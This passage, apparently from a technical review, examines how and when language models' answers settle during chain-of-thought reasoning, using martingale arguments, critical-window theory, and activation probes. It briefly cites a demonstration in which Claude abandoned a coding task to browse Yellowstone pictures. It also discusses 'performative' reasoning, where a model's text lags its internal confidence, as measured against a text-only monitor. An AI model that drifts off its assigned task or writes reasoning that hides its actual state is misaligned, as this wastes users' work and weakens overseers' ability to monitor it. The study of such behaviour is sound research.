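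Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before each reply were largely unaffected, so the feedback isn't inevitable. It also led to a gradual decline here, so it can make a change persist without making it sudden.

### What sampling alone implies

Even without knowing anything about the model, it is possible to work out how much an answer's probability must move. Choose an answer A, and let q_t be its resampled answer probability after t tokens. Every continuation has to begin with some next token w, so:

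q_t = Σ_w p(w | x_{≤t}) · q_{t+1}(w)

Here x_{≤t} is the text so far, and q_{t+1}(w) is the probability of A after the model adds w. The right-hand side is the average of the possible next values, so the expected next value equals the present one. In the earlier example, where A has a probability of 69%, "so" raises it by 21 percentage points and "but" lowers it by 49. The model writes "so" 70% of the time and "but" 30% of the time, so the two changes cancel out on average (0.7 × 21 = 0.3 × 49).

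Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. *Just on Time* (2026) uses the same property in a proof about models that can fill in a text's tokens in any order. The property holds only if the researcher chooses A in advance and the program draws the trace and the continuations in the same way, with the same temperature and limit on total length. The model doesn't have to be rational or well calibrated. Even if it is always wrong, its resampled probabilities form a martingale.

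The rule also fixes the total amount of movement. Write d_t for the change at token t and q for the starting probability. When the text is finished, at token T, the answer is known, so q_T is either 1 or 0. Squaring the total change gives:

(q_T − q)² = Σ_t d_t² + 2 Σ_{s<t} d_s · d_t

Whatever the earlier change d_s was, the later change d_t is zero on average, so the products in the second sum average zero as well. The left-hand side is (1 − q)² with probability q and q² with probability 1 − q. This leaves:

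E[ Σ_t d_t² ] = q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

An answer that starts at 30% therefore has an expected sum of squared changes of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each jump of at least 30 points contributes at least 0.3², or 0.09, so a text can contain at most 2.3 such jumps on average. A single token could account for the whole sum by moving the answer's probability to 100% in three texts out of ten and to 0% in the other seven. If the movement were instead spread over 100 equal steps, each would be about 5 points (√0.0021 = 0.046), and over 1,000 steps, about 1.5 points.

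Because sampling ends in a single answer, a probability that starts at 30% must finish at 0% or 100%. Both sharp and gradual paths satisfy the rule, so sampling doesn't explain why much of the movement should happen at a few tokens.

The rule does limit jumps when the outcome is nearly certain from the start. For an answer that starts at 98%, the expected total is only 0.02, which allows at most about one 30-point jump per five texts. This fits the finding that no jumps were detected in GPT-3.5's coin-tracking texts, where one answer was nearly always close to certain from the first token.

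Sampling noise makes the total hard to check on real traces. With 30 continuations at each of 300 positions and a true probability that stays near 30%, noise alone adds about 4.2 to the sum of squared changes, twenty times the expected 0.21. A researcher would have to subtract an estimate of the noise or draw far more continuations.

### Why greedy decoding and forced answers escape the rule

Under greedy decoding, each prefix has only one continuation, so the probability of any answer is 0% or 100% from the first token and never changes. The rule fails more misleadingly when a program writes the trace greedily but samples the continuations. In the example above, every such trace would contain "so" and gain 21 points, with no "but" traces to balance the gain. Many such steps could add up to a steady rise. Writing the trace at a lower temperature than the continuations can have a similar effect,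 because it also favours more likely tokens.

The rule doesn't apply to forced answers because the researcher ends the reasoning by adding text that the model would usually not have written. The probability of a forced answer therefore doesn't have to equal its average value one token later. In the multiplication example, the forced-answer probability of 1,776 rises from 10% to 99% in almost every trace, which is too predictable a rise for a martingale.

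Forced answers would obey the rule under stronger assumptions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives the rule for a transformer's immediate predictions of actions, if the model behaves like an ideal Bayesian learner and generates its continuations from its own predictions. A model that needs to write out a multiplication isn't behaving like an ideal learner, because an ideal learner would already know the product.

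The beliefs that models express in words don't follow the rule either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model read another model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed at the start and at the end. They then fitted a line to the changes:

Δb = β₁ · b_start + β₀ + error

If the beliefs formed a martingale, β₁ would be zero, because the starting belief could not predict the change. He et al. found widespread violations on forecasting questions, questions about values, and decisions on academic papers. The beliefs tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the ratings describe the wording of the text, not the share of continuations that reach a given answer.

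### The theory of critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proposes a theory of where sudden shifts occur in any model that generates its output by reversing a gradual loss of information. Diffusion image generators, for example, start from random noise and remove it step by step. In a language model, the corresponding loss is the deletion of tokens from the end of a text, which the model reverses by writing new ones.

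Suppose a model has written a story about a cat, and a researcher deletes the end and has the model write a new ending. If the researcher deletes only a few tokens, the story will almost certainly still be about a cat. If the deletion reaches back past the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog. The critical window is the stretch of text between these two deletion points.

The theory assumes that the model's texts fall into groups, each with its own distribution:

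p(x) = Σ_θ w_θ · p^θ(x)

Here w_θ is the share of texts in group θ. The theory assumes nothing about what the texts in a group look like, so the groups can be, for example, cat and dog stories or right and wrong solutions. The groups resemble the latent concepts in the Bayesian account of examples in a prompt, except that the model writes the evidence itself.

The main theorem compares a small group S with a larger group L that contains it. Let S be cat stories, L all pet stories, and R the remaining stories, which are about ships. Write S_k, L_k and R_k for the same groups after the last k tokens have gone, and TV for the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without any overlap. The theorem has two conditions:

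TV(S_k, L_k) ≤ ε  and  TV(L_k, R_k) ≥ 1 − ε²

The first means that what remains of the cat stories looks almost like what remains of pet stories in general. The second means that what remains of a pet story could hardly ever belong to a ship story. If both hold and the model completes the shortened cat stories, the results satisfy:

TV(completed stories, L) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

W is the share of texts in R divided by the share in L. With ε = 0.05 and equal shares, the distance is at most 0.085. The new stories are therefore almost indistinguishable from a random selection of pet stories, so they are still certain to be about a pet, but no longer certain to be about a cat.

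The proof has two steps. First, the shortened cat stories look like shortened pet stories, so their continuations must also look alike. Second, the remaining text practically rules out ship stories, so the model continues it almost as if only pet stories existed.

The theorem requires a point in the text where it is already certain that there is a pet, but not what kind. If one word reveals both, no such point exists and the bound gives no information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but show that it doesn't in several particular cases.

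### A window without a jump

One of these cases has only two groups. In a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude broke off a coding task and looked at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. Li and colleagues assume that ordinary coding sessions and sessions that turn to Yellowstone look the same up to some token and have almost no prefixes in common k tokens later, so the critical window is those k tokens. If one session in a hundred turned to Yellowstone, the probability of that outcome would rise from 1% to nearly 100% within the window in those sessions. The shift is sudden because of the assumption that k is small, so the example doesn't explain why the two kinds of session separate so quickly.

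Li and colleagues model mathematical problem-solving as a random walk that moves up or down one step at a time and solves the problem if it reaches a certain height. In a strong mode the walk goes up with probability 0.5 + Δ, and in a weak mode with probability 0.5 − Δ. They prove that the width of the window is proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the text. The window can still be long. With Δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, their formula doesn't guarantee that the steps have revealed the mode until there have been about 2,000 of them.

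Each step in that walk changes the probability of the strong mode by at most about five percentage points, because an upward step multiplies its odds by only 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The change within a critical window can therefore be entirely gradual.

The window can also be wide when each trace changes abruptly. The theorem compares whole groups of texts, so the window has to cover nearly all the points at which it becomes clear which group a text belongs to. If every trace settles at a single token, but that token can be anywhere from the 50th to the 500th, the window is about 450 tokens wide. Window width therefore doesn't measure how sharp the change is in any one trace.

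For some problems, mathematicians have proved that the transition is narrow. In one of them, each example consists of s random numbers and a result, and the result is either the sum of k of those numbers plus some noise, or unrelated to them. The examples reveal whether a rule exists at a threshold of about:

N* = 2k · ln(s/k) / ln(1 + k/σ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise. For s = 10,000, k = 50 and σ² = 1, the threshold is about 135 examples. As s grows without limit, an ideal learner does no better than guessing with 10% fewer examples than the threshold, and is almost always right with 10% more. Li and colleagues show that this produces a critical window for in-context learning, and here its narrowness follows from the problem itself. However, the result applies to an ideal learner and very large s, and they did not test whether language models behave this way.

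### Several decisions in one text

A text can contain several windows, which Li and colleagues arrange in a tree. The root contains all texts, each branch splits a group into smaller ones, and a finished text follows one path from the root to a leaf. Deleting more tokens moves the text back towards the root. The order in which a model settles features depends on the order of generation, so a model that filled in the same texts from right to left would settle the last feature first.

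They tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B to complete five sentences with one of two words each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja" and "Dog" or "Cat". They cut a response at different points, generated new endings and measured how often all five choices matched the original response, using 10,000 generations. If both words were always equally likely, this share would be about 3% before the first choice and would double with each choice, reaching 100% after the fifth. The model's actual preferences may have been less even, but the jumps came where the theory predicted, at the tokens that identified each choice.

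Li and colleagues could name those positions in advance, so this is a real prediction, but it was easy to make because the prompt listed the possible choices and the outcome consisted of the tokens the model selected.

### Critical windows in chains of thought

To study ordinary reasoning, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-7B on 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each response off at different points, had the model complete it 100 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer, right or wrong. If that frequency rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cutoff to the next, they counted the rise as a critical window. On the MATH benchmark, 42.2% of Llama's responses contained a critical window, compared with 30.2% for Phi-3 and 16.6% for Qwen.

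With 100 continuations per point, sampling noise cannot plausibly explain a rise that large, but the rise may have been gradual between the two points.

Responses with a critical window were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. The table shows the difference in percentage points on five of the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 41 | 36 | 46 |
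| AQuA (word problems) | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73 | 28 | 40 |

These gaps don't show that critical windows cause mistakes. The curve shows the probability of the answer the response eventually gave, so it has to end near 100%. An answer that starts at 20% has to gain about eighty points, while one that starts at 90% can gain only about ten unless it first becomes less likely. Large rises will therefore be more common on questions where the model is uncertain, and models also make more mistakes on those questions. Comparing responses to the same question would remove part of this effect.

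Li and colleagues also report that the jumps occur at important steps, but their example from Phi-3 shows that a critical window can be a step towards a wrong answer. In the problem, the first term of an arithmetic sequence equals the third term minus the second, and the fourth term is 8. The researchers write that the correct formula first appears in the critical window, but the model treats the third term as the second plus twice the common difference and answers 16/5 instead of 2.

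### What the theory predicts and what it redescribes

The theory can be circular, like the conjecture that a forking token changes the leading concept. If the groups are "texts that end in Mia Sara" and "texts that end in Robin Tunney", the theory places the critical window where the ending starts to become predictable from the text. Measuring the resampled probability already shows where that happens.

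The theory also predicts that new endings sampled between two windows should resemble a random sample from the whole larger group, not just share its general topic. If a trace so far determines that the solution will use algebra but not which equation, resampling should produce the different algebraic solutions in their usual proportions. A researcher could test this by collecting algebraic solutions separately and comparing the two sets. The chain-of-thought experiments didn't test it because they measured only whether the final answer stayed the same.

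The theory also cannot identify the decisive token in a new question unless someone already knows where the groups separate. Finding out usually requires generating many texts from each group, which takes about as much work as measuring the shift directly. The theory would be more useful if researchers could locate the windows in one set of questions and use them to predict where the windows fall in another.

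### Decisive choices and completed calculations

The theory concerns what the model will eventually write, so it covers decisive choices but not completed calculations. At a decisive choice, the model could well have written something else that would have led to a different answer. A completed calculation makes available a result that the model would almost always have reached anyway. Measuring both probabilities at the same point helps to tell them apart:

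| Forced answer probability | Resampled answer probability | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Almost level | The model has finished a calculation that it nearly always gets right | "1,920 − 144 = 1,776" |
| Almost level | Jumps | The model has made a choice whose result it cannot yet state | The error "3 × 48 = 154" early in a calculation |
| Jumps | Jumps | The model has stated an answer that was still open | A guess between two names |

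A calculation can also be a decisive event. Suppose a model gets a particular multiplication right only 60% of the time, an error there always leads to a wrong answer, and the remaining steps never fail. Completing the multiplication correctly then raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 100%. This may account for the unexplained rises that Bachmann and colleagues found at easy arithmetic steps, since the model often made mistakes there.

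Li and colleagues compared the two measurements for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave its original answer less often when they made it answer directly from a shortened response than when they let it continue. The gap was much larger on the two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and AQuA, than on the others, where it was very small. They suggest that an answer may be harder to extract from the middle of a mathematical solution, as we would expect if many jumps in forced answers there mark the end of a calculation. But the comparison averages over whole benchmarks, so it can't show whether a particular jump does.

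## What can be read from a model's internal activations when the answer settles?

Forced answering and resampling both work from the text a model writes. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token. From these, they can often tell what the final answer will be, or whether it has settled, before the model states it. But these readings rarely show exactly when the answer changes, and most experiments don't test whether the model uses the information.

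### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the final answer, from activations. In the simplest case it is linear. If h is the activation at one token, the probe computes:

p(y | h) = softmax(W h + b)_y

Researchers fit W and b to examples whose labels they know, without changing the language model. They then test the probe on new examples, preferably from different questions, because neighbouring tokens in one text tend to have similar activations and the same label. The probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison, because a probe that always predicts "right" is 77% accurate if 77% of the labels are "right".

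A probe's good accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. If a prompt contains "B = 2 + 3" and the activation represents each number by its position along a line, even a linear probe can add the numbers when the model hasn't. The model may also have computed the 5 without using it later. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

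### When results become readable in arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did both. Their problems are short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, followed by the question A = ?. Three solved examples showed the model how to write out the steps. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a value as readable from the first token at which a probe in any layer exceeded 90% accuracy. The version that Kudo and colleagues published in March 2026 gives these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

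| Value | Calculations needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | First readable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 51% | "C = 3" |
| B | 2 | 23% | "B = 5" |
| A (final answer) | 3 | 18% | "A = 6" |

Each value became readable in the equation that stated it, and the probes' accuracy began to rise a few tokens before the digit. An accuracy of 18% is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit. In a simpler type of problem, the best probe for the final answer scored exactly 17.8% before the reasoning in five of the nine models tested, presumably because that was the most common digit's share. The probes therefore couldn't read the final answer until the model had written out the steps. This fits the earlier explanation that some jumps in forced answers mark the end of a calculation.

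The researchers used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different problem, to find out which activations the model uses. If the model then gives the other problem's answer, it must be using information from the patched activations. Pat
ches in the reasoning often changed the final answer, whereas patches in the prompt had little effect. A probe could read the value of B at "B = 2 + 3" in the prompt about half the time, but Qwen2.5-7B didn't rely on it, since patching that equation had almost no effect on whether the model later wrote "B = 5". In models from other families, patching the prompt did have a weak effect.

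Kudo and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed during patching, so the experiment can't show whether activations in the prompt affect which reasoning the model writes, a question they expressly leave aside. The fixed reasoning also repeats "B = 2 + 3", so the model could work from that copy. In addition, they patched one equation and four layers at a time. Like the earlier experiment with carries, this test can miss information that the model could take from either of two places.

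A value can also stop being readable at later steps. When Llama-3.2-3B got a problem wrong, the probe had often found the correct value at an earlier step.

### Comparing probes with the written reasoning

The arithmetic problems follow a rigid format, so researchers can train one probe for each position. Ordinary reasoning traces have no such format. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance there. They used attention probes instead, which combine the activations of many tokens. In its basic form, such a probe computes a weighted average:

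c_t = Σ_{j≤t} a_j · W h_j, with a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_{k≤t} exp(q · h_k)

The probe learns both q and W, so it can give most of the weight to the few tokens that carry information about the answer.

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer: a probe, a forced answer, and a monitor that reads only the text. The monitor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and either named the answer the trace had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell.

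On MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. They measure it by how much the rates of improvement differ, on average over the trace:

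performativity = | Δ(probe accuracy) − Δ(monitor accuracy) |

They also calculate it with forced answers in place of the probe:

| Model | Benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

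The difference between the benchmarks is enormous for DeepSeek-R1, but for gpt-oss-120b the value only falls by about half.

The monitor is bound to lag on easy questions, because it is told to wait until the text indicates an answer. The probe also has an advantage on these questions, because if a model's first guess is nearly always its final answer, a probe that reads the first guess also predicts the final answer. Predicting the final answer early doesn't show that the answer could no longer change. Resampling from the same points would test this, but Boppana and colleagues think it would take too much compute for models of this size.

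They also checked whether expressions of doubt or sudden insight match changes in the probe's prediction. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The monitor model found 0.020 such expressions per step in these traces and 0.045 in the others. This roughly twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts.

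Expressions of reconsideration and large shifts in the probe's output didn't come in a consistent order. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to express reconsideration within ten steps of a large shift as at other times. It didn't show this pattern on GPQA Diamond, and gpt-oss-120b tended to express reconsideration before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the number of steps in the window.

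Individual traces can be clearer. In a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's probability for an answer that would fit Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began discussing the differences in Python 3, and the probe's prediction switched to another answer at about the same time.

### Does task difficulty or model family matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on how difficult the task is for the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* argues that model family matters more than difficulty, since gemma-4-26B-A4B settled on its answers much earlier in its traces than gpt-oss-20b across the benchmarks.

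The two findings are compatible. Boppana and colleagues compare activations with what the text reveals, while the second study locates the largest rise in forced-answer confidence. The second study also excludes questions that a model can answer correctly without reasoning. Performative reasoning should be most common on those questions, so excluding them removes much of the effect of difficulty.

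The table above suggests that both factors matter. Averaged over the two models, the difference between probe and monitor is 0.31 higher on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it is 0.12 higher for gpt-oss-120b than for DeepSeek-R1. With forced answers, the two models have almost the same average. However, two models and two benchmarks are too few for a general ranking. The benchmarks also differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall.

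Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and found that probes could generally read the final answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier in the larger of these models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A fair comparison of the effects of difficulty and model family would use the same measure and the same questions for every model, including the easy ones, and account for how often each model answers correctly without reasoning.

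### Can a probe find the commitment boundary?

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for everyday use. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* therefore trained attention probes to recognise its three stages: no guess, intermediate guess and final guess. The probe receives the activation at the last token of the current sentence and a limited number of earlier ones, so it can run while the model is writing. The answer is treated as settled when the probe has predicted "final guess" for two sentences in a row.

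The researchers trained the probes on part of MATH-500 and tested them on the rest and on the study's three other benchmarks. The delay in the last column is a share of the trace:

| Model | Test questions | Detected | Fired too early | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other benchmarks | 69–97% | 3–20% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
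| gemma-4-26B-A4B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 15% | 30% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | Other benchmarks | 98–99% | 0% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other benchmarks | 78–98% | 0–21% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

The probes transfer to other kinds of questions, but their detection rates are less impressive than they look. The paper defines detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary, which is hard to reconcile with the median delay of 19% for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 unless a typical trace has only about ten sentences. The detection rate probably counts any firing at or after the boundary. By that standard, a probe that always fired at the last sentence would detect every boundary and never fire early.

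The probes locate the exact point where the answer settles in at most 27% of traces. The firing rule may cause part of this imprecision, because a probe can fire exactly at the boundary only if it already predicted "final guess" one sentence too early. Even so, with delays of up to 47% of the trace, the probes are much better at recognising that an answer has settled than at finding when it did.

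The results for gemma-4-26B-A4B are also inconsistent. The main table lists a detection rate of 62% on MATH-500, with the probe missing the boundary completely in 25% of traces. The appendix lists 95% and no misses for the best configuration, which, according to the paper, was used throughout.

The probes' training labels come from forced answers, so the probes learn to predict what forced answering would show, including any errors caused by the answer phrase or by the way the study defines confidence. Their success is therefore not independent evidence that the answer has settled. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* avoid this problem by learning from the answer the model eventually gives.

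### Stopping the reasoning early

If a probe correctly recognises that the answer has settled, stopping there should save tokens without changing the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested this with gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first "final guess" prediction saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy, which fell from 80% to about 71%. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved just 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probes still did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length.

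Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on both benchmarks while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA Diamond. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, but not the corresponding thresholds. The larger savings on MMLU-Redux are unsurprising, because many of its questions need little reasoning.

A probe can also estimate whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each part contained an intermediate answer. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one, then trained a probe to predict the label from the activation at the end of each part. They tested five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

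A probe's ROC-AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the MATH benchmark scored 0.84 on new MATH problems, 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.76 on AIME, but only 0.63 on logic questions. The probe's probabilities were also less reliable on harder problems, off by an average of 28 percentage points on AIME compared with 3 on MATH.

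Some of this information is available before the model writes the intermediate answer. The probe's accuracy on MATH was 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate at the end and probably more accurate earlier. ROC-AUC is the fairer measure because the researchers weighted right and wrong answers differently during training, which can lower plain accuracy.

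The probe was still useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. When the model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a probe-based rule that used a similar number of tokens.

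Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information. Their experiment shows that a stopping rule can use it better than the model does. The model may still use it to some extent, since the researchers didn't test whether altering the information changed the model's behaviour.

### Do activations reveal the paths not taken?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, studied activations at forking points. They applied Forking Paths Analysis to Llama-3.2-3B and trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token, using ten word problems from AQuA. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and resampled distributions:

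| Source of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| The same probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B, reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B's own activations | 0.11 |

Activations from another model, Gemma-2-2B, reduce the error from 0.85 to 0.19, so most of the improvement is available from the text alone. Llama's own activations reduce it further, to 0.11. This may be because they contain information about Llama's next steps that the text doesn't, or because Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model, represents the text less well.

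The test of the probes also seems to have been easy. The researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions, apparently from the same texts they used for training. Outcome distributions stay steady over long stretches, so a probe could do well by recognising which stretch a token belongs to. A harder test would use new questions and measure the error just before and after a fork.

When the answer depends on which tokens are sampled, no probe could fully predict it from earlier activations. Those activations can contain the probabilities of the possible outcomes, but not the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

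Zur and colleagues also tested whether activation steering works better before the answer settles. They built the steering vector as in the persona experiments, from 500 texts that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended in other answers. They added the vector from token t onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success at t as the chosen answer's frequency in these continuations minus its resampled probability without steering.

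In the main example, a shopkeeper sells a book at a new price, and the model has to work out the percentage profit or loss. The right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution moved sharply to a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer had worked fairly well until then, but its success fell almost to zero afterwards. Across the positions in this text, steering success correlated moderately with the right answer's probability (0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale).

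Zur and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models are easier to steer while they are uncertain. But the S-shaped curve could produce the same drop even if steering had an equally strong effect on the log odds throughout. Steering that raises an answer's probability from 50% to 88% would raise it from 1% to only 7%, and at 7%, ten continuations would not include that answer about half the time. To show that the model became harder to steer, the researchers would have to compare the effects in log odds, with many more continuations after the fork. The evidence is also preliminary, since the study is a workshop paper from July 2025 and its steering experiments cover only four questions.

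### What would count as a mechanism?

To explain a sudden shift mechanistically, researchers would have to identify components of the model, such as attention heads, and show that altering them moves or removes the shift. Altering a similar number of other components should have much less effect. The altered model should also still answer ordinary questions, because severe damage to the model could remove a shift too.

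In the example with the two actresses, researchers could leave "Mia" in the text and disable the heads that carry information from that name to later tokens. If those heads cause the shift, the probability of Robin Tunney should recover at least partly. When the shift comes from completing a calculation, altering the components that combine the intermediate results should delay or prevent the jump in the forced answer.

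A model's activations can influence the text that leads up to its answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 models towards a different noun as the answer and found that the models also changed the article before it, for example from "an" to "a". The study didn't test whether the same activations cause sudden shifts in the answer without steering.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a number puzzle, using DeepSeek-R1's training recipe. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from checking its answers. They consider these heads a necessary part of what may be a larger circuit, and they found similar components in a general reasoning model. This explains part of how a model checks an answer, but checking can leave the answer's probability unchanged.

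For in-context learning, the closest result is Arditi's experiment with the word grid. Switching off induction heads lowered accuracy far more than switching off random heads, so induction heads contribute to the model's predictions there, but the accuracy had risen over hundreds of words. Running the same test on a prompt where one more example changes the answer would show whether induction heads can also cause a sudden jump.
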